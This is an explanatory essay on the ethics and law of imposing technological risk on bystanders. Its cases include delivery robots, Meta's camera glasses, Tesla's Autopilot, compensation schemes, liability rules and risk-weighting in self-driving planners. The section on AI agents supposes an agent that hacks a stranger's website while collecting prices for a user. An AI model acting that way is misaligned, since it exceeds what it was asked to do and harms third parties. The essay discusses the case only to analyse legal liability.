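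The philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of any new technology as a social experiment, because some of its effects become known only after people start living with it. In 2016 he proposed sixteen conditions for such experiments. He asks that the people exposed be informed, have some influence over the experiment and be able to withdraw from it, and that a democratically legitimate body approve it, but he does not require each person's consent. The people running the experiment should first look for other ways to learn about the risks. They should then contain those risks, expand gradually, monitor the results, and be able and willing to stop. They should also protect vulnerable people, distribute risks and benefits fairly, and make any harm reversible or compensate for it.

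The robot company could meet several of these conditions by starting in a single district. In a district of 100,000 residents, the robots would be expected to cause one death every ten years. A year without a death would therefore be weak evidence that the robots were safe, so the company would also have to monitor near misses and minor injuries. Letting people withdraw would be harder, because the company could keep its robots off one resident's street but not away from that resident everywhere in the district.

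### Notice, monitoring and the power to stop

Each of these substitutes does part of what consent does. Notice helps people who can change their route, but a sign saying that robots use this pavement doesn't give anyone permission to endanger the people who read it. Monitoring can reveal that a risk is larger than expected and help establish who caused an injury. Infection researchers can analyse the strains circulating near a study to check whether one has escaped from it, but this detects an escape only after someone has been infected.

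The power to stop a project comes closest to the right to withdraw, especially if the people at risk hold it themselves or elect the officials who do. It can also end useful projects for bad reasons. Steel describes trials of a drug for preventing HIV in Cambodia and Cameroon in the early 2000s. Some critics raised serious concerns, such as who would care for participants after the trial. Others spread rumours that the drug contained HIV, and the authorities in both countries cancelled the trials. Doctors now routinely prescribe drugs to prevent HIV.

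Public consultation often doesn't give the public control over the decision. US regulators let some emergency research proceed without consent when patients can't give it, but require researchers to consult the community. According to Steel, the researchers should consider what people say but don't have to follow it. A robot company that held public meetings on the same terms would learn more about residents' objections, but it could still launch its service even if every resident who attended opposed it.

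### Can a wearer consent for the people on camera?

A lawsuit over Meta's AI glasses raises the problem of consent for people who appear in recordings. The glasses have a camera and microphones, and wearers can ask an AI system about what they are looking at. The suit began in federal court in California in March 2026, after two Swedish newspapers reported that workers in Kenya were reviewing intimate footage from the glasses. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta had misled buyers about privacy. On August 31 they amended the complaint to include bystanders, non-customers whom the glasses had allegedly filmed without their knowledge, as Hong reports in *‘Feeding the beast’* (2026). Meta disputes the allegations. Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders* describes the suit as consolidated and the bystanders as a proposed class, which means the court has yet to decide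 whether they can sue as a group.

A light on the glasses shows when the camera is recording. The amended complaint argues that this isn't enough. It says that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be filmed hasn't agreed to let Meta store the footage, show it to workers overseas and use it for AI, because Meta makes no effort to tell bystanders about these practices. Pistilli and Trevelin describe the same difficulty for a voice actor who records audiobooks, since a model trained on the recordings could imitate the actor endorsing a politician. They add that withdrawing consent later may achieve little, because removing the influence of one person's data from a trained model is difficult and may require retraining it.

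Someone wearing Meta's glasses can't consent on other people's behalf. Parents can make some decisions for their children, but they have recognised authority to do so and a duty to act in the child's interests. A wearer has no such authority over strangers or duty towards them. Meta can't rely on the terms its customers accept either. In a separate case about recordings of Facebook users' voices, a judge said the platform's terms would be "controlling", according to Law360's *Meta 'Voiceprint' Privacy Suit Turns On Use Terms, Judge Says*. But people who just walk past someone wearing the glasses haven't accepted any terms.

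Some wearers may not even control what the glasses record. *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a reviewer in Kenya who doubted that people filmed undressing or using the toilet knew they were being recorded. Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* summarises another lawsuit, in which a wearer alleges that his glasses recorded conversations although he hadn't said the words that activate them.

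A wearer who does have control can ask people directly, or stop recording. *Evaluating Users’ Experiences of a Child Multimodal Wearable Device* describes a study in which young children wore a recording device at home. Relatives and carers could be recorded if they consented. When a neighbour or delivery worker came to the door, the parents would have to turn the device off or change their routine to avoid recording them. This is practical in a house with a few visitors, but on a busy street the same rule would keep the glasses off almost all the time.

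### What a majority can license

Individual consent is impractical for most public risks, which leaves people to decide together. Green calls for a society-wide conversation about AI that includes both the government and the public, and expects technology companies' lawyers to make the decisions otherwise. Steel argues that communities already consent to research through democratic law. A community can decide how everyone may drive, even though no pedestrian can forbid a particular person to drive past. On this view, researchers who obey the laws of a legitimate state have its people's permission and don't need to ask them again.

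This argument works better for medical research, which detailed regulations already cover, than for a machine that legislators have never considered. If a city's traffic laws don't mention delivery robots, a company can obey all of them without the community ever having decided to allow the robots. Treating the lack of a rule as approval is the same mistake as treating a pedestrian's silence as consent.

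An explicit vote would be better evidence of approval. If every resident of the robot city could vote, a majority in favour would have to include more than 4 million non-users, even if all the subscribers voted yes. Such a majority would give the robots much more legitimacy than the company could. But a vote protects non-users less as the service grows, and with 6 million subscribers, the users could outvote everyone else.

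Some of the people at risk can't vote, including children and commuters from outside the city, and others can vote but have little influence. Steel accepts that a state can't speak for a group it treats with open indifference or abuse, but wants to keep such exceptions narrow. Every government represents some groups badly, and if that cancelled its authority, it couldn't regulate traffic or food safety either.

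Giving each affected group a veto isn't an easy solution. Steel discusses a French trial of an antibiotic for preventing sexually transmitted infections in gay men. Gay men outside the trial had an interest in its results, and so did anyone else who might catch those infections or be harmed by resistance to the drug. In the robot city, wheelchair users might reasonably ask for a veto over how robots use the pavement. Housebound people who depend on deliveries could ask for one too, and the two groups might disagree.

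A majority can settle how a city shares a small risk when residents disagree but need a common rule. The decision has more authority if it spreads the risk fairly evenly and a later vote could reverse it. But the people who voted no still haven't consented. If all the risk fell on the 10,000 people who live on the busiest routes, the other 9.99 million residents could easily outvote them, and the 10,000 would have the same complaint as before the vote.

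The size of the risk matters too. Review committees sometimes refuse to let consenting adults take extreme risks, so a majority needs an even stronger justification for imposing such risks on people who have refused them. The majority's authority is weakest when a mistake would leave nobody alive to reverse it, as with human extinction. Even when a city is entitled to allow the robots, its vote doesn't waive the claims of the people they injure.

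## Paying those who are harmed

A company that can't get everyone's consent could offer to pay for the harm it does. Payment seems to answer a non-user's complaint if it leaves them no worse off. That is how Nozick defined *full compensation*, in a passage that Endörfer adopts. It compares the victim's life after the accident and the payment with the life they would have had without either:

well-being with the accident and the payment ≥ well-being with neither

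Suppose a robot breaks a resident's wrist, and the resident loses wages and spends weeks in pain. Full payment makes up for the lost wages and the pain as well as the hospital bill.

Even full compensation can be a poor deal, because it only returns people to where they started. If the company had asked a resident beforehand, the resident might have held out for a share of its profits. Nozick thought it unfair for one side to keep all the gains, so paying afterwards is a weak excuse for not asking first when the company could have.

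Some conduct is wrong even if the victim is fully compensated. Endörfer imagines someone who loads five of a revolver's six chambers, fires at a stranger's legs and then pays in full for the injury. The stranger can still object to being shot at, as well as to the injury. Endörfer therefore treats compensation as something people may owe when their risky but otherwise acceptable activity hurts others, even if they did nothing wrong.

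### Paying for the risk or for the harm

A company can pay everyone it puts at risk or only the people it injures. Endörfer compares the two using the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a busy flight path and loses his left arm when debris falls from an airliner. In the example, ten million people live under flight paths and get nothing from air travel, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of such an injury.

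Assume that $500,000 would fully compensate Jeb. The airlines could promise that sum to each victim, or give everyone under the flight paths 50 cents and nothing more. With ten expected victims, either scheme should cost $5 million. Each person's expected payment is also the same:

$500,000 × 1/1,000,000 = $0.50

But under the second scheme, the airlines could tell a man who has just lost an arm that they settled their debt to him with 50 cents. Endörfer calls this callous and thinks it counts against ex ante contractualism, which judges a scheme only by each person's prospects beforehand. Flights with compensation give Jeb better prospects than flights without it, so the view can explain why he should get something, but not why he should get the $500,000. If the airlines raised the certain payment to $1, the view would favour the $1.

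An ex ante contractualist could reply that people have a duty to help Jeb anyway, as they would if he had fallen off a barn. Endörfer answers that if the duty covers only emergency care, Jeb gets no prosthesis and no replacement for his lost income, although others could easily afford both. If the duty is generous enough to leave him as well off as the $500,000 would, he has no serious complaint left, and ex post contractualists can allow air travel too. Ex ante contractualists then lose much of one of their main arguments, that ex post contractualism forbids too much. The argument still applies when victims die, because no amount of aid can help them.

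Another reply, from Yunmeng Cai, is that guaranteed compensation reassures everyone who lives with the risk. Endörfer doubts that people worry much about a one-in-a-million chance of going uncompensated, and adds that the airlines could pay a little extra to make up for the worry.

The objection from risk aversion is harder to dismiss. People buy insurance because they would rather lose a small sum for certain than risk a ruinous loss, so they might reject 50 cents and insist on the guarantee. Endörfer answers that they would still accept some certain payment. The payment needn't be large. Suppose Jeb has $1 million and his well-being rises with the logarithm of his wealth, a standard way to model caution about money. Losing half his wealth would lower his well-being by ln 2, or about 0.69 units. He would accept a one-in-a-million chance of that loss in return for about 69 cents.

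Paying 69 cents to ten million people would cost $6.9 million instead of $5 million, so the passengers who fund the scheme might object. Endörfer replies that contractualists can't add up the passengers' small losses, and that the certain payment won't always be more expensive. With ten million passengers, the difference is only 19 cents each, but if Jeb and his neighbours don't mind which scheme they get, even that is a reason to choose the guarantee. The ex ante contractualist can then say that Jeb should receive his $500,000, but only because it saves each passenger 19 cents, not because he lost an arm.

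Offering both the 50 cents and the $500,000 does not help either. A certain payment of $1 has the same expected value as that package, so Endörfer's objection applies again.

### The same sum in the robot city

The robot company could pay each non-user $13 a year for the risk, or pay $13 million for each non-user it kills:

$13 × 9 million people = $13 million × 9 deaths = $117 million

Either scheme would cost each subscriber $117 a year, but they differ in what happens if the risk estimate is wrong. If the true risk is 1.6 in a million, the $13 payment is $7.80 too low, and residents may never find out. Payments for deaths would rise automatically, to about $187 million a year on average. A post by the Institute for Law & AI describes this as a general advantage of making companies pay after harm occurs, because people don't first have to agree on how dangerous a technology is.

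Paying victims is also easier to administer, since the company would handle about nine claims a year instead of 9 million payments. But it works only if victims or their families can identify the company and prove what happened.

### Death

Both schemes use the $13 million figure, which comes from what people will pay to avoid very small risks. Someone who would accept $13 for a one-in-a-million chance of death wouldn't accept $13 million to die tomorrow, because they couldn't spend it. By Nozick's definition, no payment after a death can fully compensate the person who died.

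This partly reverses the verdict in Jeb's case. If a robot kills a resident, the $13 is the only payment the resident ever receives. A resident with no family or favourite cause might reasonably prefer it to $13 million that would go to a distant cousin. For a parent of young children, the larger payment is worth much more, since it would replace lost income and fulfil the parent's wish to provide for them. The children also have their own claim, because the death harms them too. So a company that had paid every resident $13 would still be callous if it told the children it owed them nothing.

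Compensation can therefore help justify the broken wrists the robots cause, but not the nine deaths. The company needs another justification for the deaths, for instance that the robots replaced vans that killed twice as many people. Even then, paying the families is part of what it owes.

### Negligence and strict liability

*Negligence*, the usual American rule for accidents, requires an injured person to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care. *Strict liability* requires whoever caused the harm to pay, however careful they were. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* gives the example of a neighbour's dog that slips through the fence and damages a car. The neighbour has to pay no matter how good the fence was.

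American courts also apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can seriously endanger others even when people do them carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives blasting and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and compares developing the most advanced AI models to them.

The two rules differ most when reasonable care wouldn't have prevented the harm. Under the Hand formula, the robot company isn't negligent for rejecting the slower design. If it has also taken every other worthwhile precaution, the families of the people its robots kill get no compensation, even though they never used the service. Under strict liability, the company pays them and can recover the money from its subscribers.

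Strict liability wouldn't necessarily make the robots safer. Even if the company had to pay $13 million for every death, including subscribers' deaths, the slower design would cost more than it saved in damages.

The rule has more effect on whether the company runs the service. Suppose the robots were worth only $100 a year to each subscriber, and no affordable precaution could make them safer. Under negligence, the company could charge subscribers up to $100 million a year and pay nothing for the ten deaths. Under strict liability, it would owe $130 million, so it would not run the service. That is the better result here, because the service does more harm than good.

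But strict liability can also keep out services that do more good than harm. Suppose the same robots reduced traffic, and this was worth $10 a year to each of the 9 million non-users. The total benefit would be $190 million, more than the $130 million in harm. But the company would still stay out, because it can't charge non-users for lighter traffic.

The problem is worse if strict liability applies only to new technology. Suppose a delivery company's vans kill 20 residents a year and robots would kill 10. If the company operates its vans carefully, it pays nothing for those deaths under negligence, but it would owe $130 million a year for the robot deaths under strict liability. It might keep the vans to save money, and ten more people would die each year than with robots. Applying strict liability to both would remove that incentive.

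*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes strict liability for all AI harms but acknowledges why lawyers find it tempting. It is hard to say what it means for a self-driving car to be careless, or to prove that a network of billions of hard-to-interpret numbers has a defect.

A company's incentive to prevent harm also depends on how much courts award. If courts awarded $3 million per death, a safety measure that cost $60 million and saved five lives would reduce the company's damages by only $15 million. The company would reject it, even though preventing those deaths is worth $65 million.

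### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The victims in a Florida case about Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, were outside the car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder and the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

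McGee settled separately with the victims' side. In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the compensatory damages were $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The total, about $43 million, is Tesla's share of losses the jury valued at about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, as Condon (2025) reports in *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*.

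Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal was pending that July. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). That limit would reduce the $200 million in punitive damages to about $128 million if it were based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, but would not reduce them if it were based on the full $129 million.

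It mattered a great deal that Benavides and Angulo were bystanders. The jury assigned McGee 67% of the blame, and none of that could be shifted onto two people standing beside a parked car. Most states bar people from recovering anything if they are mainly at fault for their own injuries, so McGee would have collected nothing in those states if he had been the one suing. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were driving the car.

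Tesla's warnings were also less useful as a defense against Benavides and Angulo, who had received no instructions and had no control over how McGee drove. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the company instructs drivers to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. McGee had ignored that instruction, and he testified that he had trusted the technology too much.

They still had to prove that Autopilot was defective. Their lawyers argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using it on roads it wasn't designed for, and should have done more to make sure they stayed attentive. American product liability is strict, meaning that even a careful manufacturer can be liable for a defective product, but the manufacturer doesn't have to pay for every accident. A robot that occasionally kills people might not count as defective if nobody knows how to build a safer one at a reasonable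 cost.

Tesla objected that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". It also argued that the verdict would discourage companies from introducing safety features. That would be a serious loss if Autopilot prevented more deaths than it caused, but a company can offer a safety feature and still restrict it to suitable roads.

The $200 million in punitive damages goes beyond full compensation. One argument for punitive damages is that many victims never sue or can't prove their case. If only one victim in five wins compensation, a company that pays ordinary damages pays for only a fifth of the harm it causes, and multiplying each award by five would correct this. But the dispute in *Benavides* was about blame. Tesla said it owed no punitive damages because it hadn't shown a reckless disregard for human life.

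### When an AI agent does the damage

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to collect some prices, and the agent breaks into a stranger's website to get them. The user didn't ask for a break-in, and the developer may have tested the agent carefully. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (October 2026), the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asked whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability in such cases if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties.

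Reasonable care can't eliminate the risk from driving either, and courts still mostly apply negligence to car accidents. So the remaining risk doesn't by itself show that agents need a stricter rule. The better argument for a stricter rule is that drivers mostly endanger one another, while the website's owner may pose no comparable risk to the developer or the user. This makes the case more like Fletcher's example of an aircraft flying over a house.

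Criminal law may not fill the gap, because the main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Stanciuc also reports Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being legally responsible. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three legal changes to hold companies responsible for how their systems behave.

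The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. But there are few precedents on how careful developers must be, or on whether the developer or the business using the agent should pay, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. The developer and the business can both influence what an agent does. If each can blame the other, the website's owner may have to sue both without knowing which made the mistake.

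### New laws and bills

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Any individual who is harmed can claim, so an injured pedestrian has the same rights as the product's buyer. Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology makes proving it excessively difficult.

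The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property and data, except property and data used professionally. It therefore does more for someone a robot hits than for a business whose website an AI agent breaks. Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict it.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence easier to prove in cases involving AI. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against a business that used an AI system carelessly therefore still depend mainly on national law.

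American proposals differ on what a victim should have to show. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. Hawley compared them to a defective toy car in his office's press release, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). Developers could face claims for defective design and failure to warn, as well as strict liability, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A Senate discussion draft from March 2026 also combines negligence and strict liability claims but would override state AI rules, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

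In autumn 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed a bill that would make AI developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, which is close to a negligence standard. The bill also covers people who operate agents and includes criminal penalties, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that supporters argued liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks.

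Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further by holding developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the bill is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue. If a carefully tested AI agent broke into a website, the website's owner might lose a suit against the developer under the Hawley–Murphy bill but win under Trahan's.

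The *strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes strict liability only for catastrophic harm and only for the few companies that develop the most advanced models. Victims wouldn't have to prove a defect, and developers couldn't defend themselves by arguing that the model had acted on its own. The bill wouldn't cover smaller harms, such as a broken wrist or a damaged website.

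### Proving who caused the harm

Even under strict liability, victims must usually show that the defendant's system caused their injury. Many scholars think AI makes this unusually difficult because models are opaque and unpredictable. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, calls this view a kind of technological exceptionalism and notes that human decisions are imperfect too. The difficulty varies widely between cases. If a robot knocks someone over, a witness can connect the robot with the injury without understanding its software, but the owner of a corrupted database may not know that an agent was involved.

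The company often holds the best evidence. In *Benavides*, Tesla failed to hand over data from the crash, which it called an honest mistake. The victims' lawyers later recovered the data, and it helped them reconstruct the moments before the crash. A victim with less money or less determined lawyers might never have obtained it, which is a reason to require companies to keep and disclose such records.

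Sometimes no record can show whether an AI system caused a particular person's loss. Suppose 100 people in a town suffer identity theft in a typical year, and the number rises to 140 after a company's AI agent leaks residents' personal details. The leak probably caused about 40 of the thefts, but the chance that it caused any one victim's theft is only 40/140, or about 29%. Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that the defendant probably caused the harm, so all 140 could lose and the company would pay nothing. A court could instead make the company pay each victim 29% of their losses. The total would be about right, but the people the leak harmed would get too little, and the others would get money for harm the company didn't cause.

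Legislators can also keep the requirement of proof but make it easier to meet. According to the policy-tracking site PolicyRisk, the AI LEAD Act would still require victims to show that the AI system was a sufficiently direct cause of their harm, but it would let courts infer a defect from some kinds of incident.

### When the company cannot pay

A victim can win in court and still get nothing if the company has no money. The limit on what a company can pay also weakens its incentive to be careful. If the fleet's only danger were a faulty update with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing 10,000 residents, the damages would be $130 billion and the expected harm $130 million a year. But a company worth $1 billion can lose at most $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year. It would save money by skipping a $2 million test that eliminated the danger.

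When a developer can't pay, one response is to let victims claim from someone else. Under the AI LEAD Act, a business that uses another company's AI system could ask the court to be dropped from a case, but only if the developer is available and solvent. If the developer had gone bankrupt, the victim could still pursue a claim against the business.

Another response is compulsory insurance. It guarantees some money for victims, and an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect the robots and charge more for dangerous ones. But if the premium doesn't depend on safety, insurance can make a company less careful by covering the cost of its accidents. Insurers also find it hard to price coverage for new systems with little accident history. And they rely on most customers not having accidents at the same time, whereas robots that share software can all fail together.

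The city could instead require the company to pay $117 million a year into a fund, so that the money collected for the risk would go to the people harmed. At $13 million per death, the fund would roughly break even if nine people died in a typical year. It would fail if 10,000 people died in its first year, and even a much larger fund couldn't cover the worst disasters, since a million deaths would come to $13 trillion. In an interview (Filan, 2024, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*), Weil calls harms "practically non-compensable" when nobody could pay for them or no courts would be left to hear the claims.

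## How self-driving software divides risk

No payment can make up for a death, so how a self-driving car drives matters most to the people around it. Its software affects both how much danger there is and who faces it. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of a car travelling between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving closer to the cyclist increases the cyclist's risk, while moving closer to the truck increases the risk to the car's own passengers, because the truck is much heavier than the car.

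Self-driving software divides risk among road users even when no accident is near. *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, from the IEAI, a research institute in Munich, mentions when a car brakes and how much distance it keeps from others. A car that brakes late for a pedestrian who is crossing saves its passenger a few seconds but leaves the pedestrian relying on its brakes.

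### The price of caution

The part of the software that chooses the car's path is its *motion planner*. A common design generates many possible paths for the next few seconds, gives each one a cost, and takes the cheapest:

cost of a path = (a × risk) + (b × delay) + (c × discomfort)

The weights a, b and c determine how much delay the car accepts to avoid a given risk, so they imply a price for safety even if nobody has written one down. In the invented city, the slower robots are worth their cost only to someone who values preventing a death at more than $20 million. A planner using that value would accept $10 worth of delay per delivery to remove a 1 in 2 million chance of killing someone. An engineer who adjusted the weights until deliveries arrived on time might never calculate the value they had placed on preventing a death.

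The formula also does not specify whose risk it includes. If it includes only the passengers' risk, the car will move towards the cyclist whenever that makes its passengers slightly safer.

### Counting everyone's risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed a planner that counts everyone's risk. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2023. For every possible path, the planner estimates a risk for each road user it has detected:

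risk = probability of a collision × estimated harm

To get the probability, a neural network predicts where the other road users are likely to be, and the planner calculates how likely the car is to overlap with each of them. Harm runs from 0 for no injury to 1 for the greatest possible injury. Geisslinger and colleagues based it on how often people suffered serious injuries in US crash records. It depends mainly on how much a collision would change a person's speed:

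change in speed = closing speed × (other party's mass ÷ combined mass)

If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 94% of the closing speed and the car's by 6%. If a 15,000 kg truck hits the same car, the car's speed changes by 91% of the closing speed. The same change in speed also harms pedestrians and cyclists more than people inside a vehicle. This estimate of harm ignores age, gender and damage to property.

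The planner then applies a cap, the *maximum acceptable risk*. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the cap and staying behind would not, the car stays behind. If every path exceeds it, the planner chooses between them on risk alone, without weighing delay or comfort. The cap is weaker than a right because the car may exceed it when there is no alternative. It also applies to one manoeuvre at a time, so it doesn't limit the total risk a fleet imposes over a year. Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose a value for the cap.

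To compare the remaining paths, the planner calculates a risk cost with three main terms:

risk cost = (w₁ × average risk) + (w₂ × average gap) + (w₃ × worst harm^γ)

The first term is the average of everyone's risk, which ranks paths in the same order as total risk does. The second is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it favours equality. The third is the severity of the worst injury anyone would suffer in a collision, however unlikely the collision is, and is meant to protect the worst-off person. The exponent γ (gamma) shrinks this number so that it doesn't dominate the other two.

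The planner also adjusts for responsibility. In the first term, it multiplies each person's risk by 1 − r, where r is higher for someone who could be in the collision only by breaking a traffic rule. Drivers of motor vehicles also get a small r for bringing a heavy machine onto the road. Because r is always below 1, everyone's risk still carries some weight, and endangering someone never counts in a plan's favor.

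### Two paths, two sets of weights

Geisslinger and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight in their first simulations, but thought that all road users should eventually agree on the weights. Geisslinger later ran an online survey to estimate what people would choose. Each of its nine questions offered two ways of dividing risk between two strangers. The 247 usable responses implied average weights of 53.5% for average risk, 34.7% for the worst harm and 11.7% for equality. Answers varied widely, most respondents were men in their twenties, and Germans were heavily overrepresented, so these weights fall far short of an agreement among all road users.

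The choice of weights can change what the car does. Suppose the car can pass closer to the cyclist or closer to the truck, at the same speed. A collision would cause the cyclist a harm of 0.8 and the passenger a harm of 0.4. The table gives risks in millionths:

| | Closer to the cyclist | Closer to the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 30 × 0.8 = 24 | 15 × 0.8 = 12 |
| Passenger's risk | 10 × 0.4 = 4 | 60 × 0.4 = 24 |
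| Average risk | 14 | 18 |
| Gap between the two | 20 | 12 |
| Worst harm | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The worst harm is the same on both paths, so only the other two terms affect the choice. With equal weights, the path near the cyclist scores 14 + 20 = 34 and the path near the truck scores 18 + 12 = 30, so the car moves towards the truck. With the survey's weights, the scores are about 9.8 and 11.0, and the car moves towards the cyclist. A cap of 20 millionths on any one person's risk would rule out both paths, and the car would have to wait behind the cyclist if that was safer.

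The result also depends on whom the planner counts. Including the truck driver, who is in no danger on either path, would reverse the decision without changing anyone's danger. The average gap would then be 16 on both paths, so the planner would choose by average risk and move the car towards the cyclist even with equal weights.

### What happened in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some taken from recordings of real traffic and others deliberately dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner with no risk term. Judging by the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner left the car's occupants about as safe as the selfish one did and greatly reduced the risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Too few accidents occurred in the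 simulation to confirm all of this.

Geisslinger repeated the comparison with the survey's weights and also tested each of the three terms alone. The table adds up the harm from all the simulated accidents, on the same scale of 0 to 1 per injury:

| Planner | The car's occupants | Everyone else | Of these, pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
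| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| All three terms | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

The planner with all three terms cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half compared with the selfish planner, while slightly increasing harm to the car's occupants. But the planner that only minimised average risk did almost as well for pedestrians and cyclists and caused less harm overall. Most of the improvement seems to have come from counting everyone's risk, rather than from the terms for equality and the worst-off.

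The equality term protected pedestrians and cyclists best, but largely by making the car's occupants much less safe. The worst-harm term did badly for everyone, including the vulnerable people it might seem to favour. A planner that ignores probability will accept a likely injury to avoid a slightly worse one that almost certainly won't happen. Harsanyi's objection to always guarding against the worst outcome applies to cars as well as to people deciding whether to cross the street.

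The simulated road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the simulation couldn't test the adjustment for responsibility. The researchers' university in Munich planned to try the software on real roads with a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023). Even on real roads, an observer might struggle to tell a selfish car from a fair one, because Geisslinger found that their paths hardly differed in any single scene, although the differences in harm added up over many scenes.

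### Later planners

A risk estimate based only on a self-driving car's own data can be too low for other road users. Suppose the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead. It has tracked the other vehicle throughout and calculates little danger, but the other driver didn't know the car was there. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) built a planner that also estimates how predictable the car is to others and calculates a second risk from their point of view.

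Tolksdorf and colleagues compared planners in 683 simulated scenarios. A planner that averaged the car's own risk estimate with one made from other road users' point of view raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered other road users' risk by 8.4% to 22.3%, compared with a planner that used only the car's estimate. A planner that used only the others' point of view had the highest total risk, because it put so much on the car. The averaging planner merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict the car and waited for a larger one when they couldn't, so it wasn't always more cautious. But the researchers had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because there are few good models of what people on the road expect a self-driving car to do.

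They criticise Geisslinger and colleagues' planner for ignoring differences in what road users can predict and in how badly a collision would hurt them. The first criticism seems right, but the second seems overstated, since the planner estimates harm differently for a cyclist and for someone inside a car.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a system by trial and error on recorded traffic instead of giving it a fixed formula for ranking paths. The system earns rewards for good driving, subject to a limit on the risk it imposes:

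maximise expected driving reward, subject to expected risk cost ≤ η

During training, a penalty for risk rises when the system's risk exceeds the limit η (eta) and falls when it is below that limit. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the researchers trained the system on them more often. They report that it imposed less risk than the systems they compared it with and still drove well. Once risk is comfortably below η, this kind of limit does little to make the system safer. The choice of η therefore largely determines how much risk the system imposes, much as the weight on risk does in an ordinary planner.

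### Should passengers bear more of the risk?

All these planners treat a passenger's risk and a pedestrian's risk alike unless someone has broken a rule or brought a heavy vehicle. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen argues that by default the passenger should bear more of the risk. In his example, Jerry's well-maintained self-driving car goes out of control in a freak accident. It can hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Someone who counted Jerry and Janey equally would have no reason to prefer either outcome.

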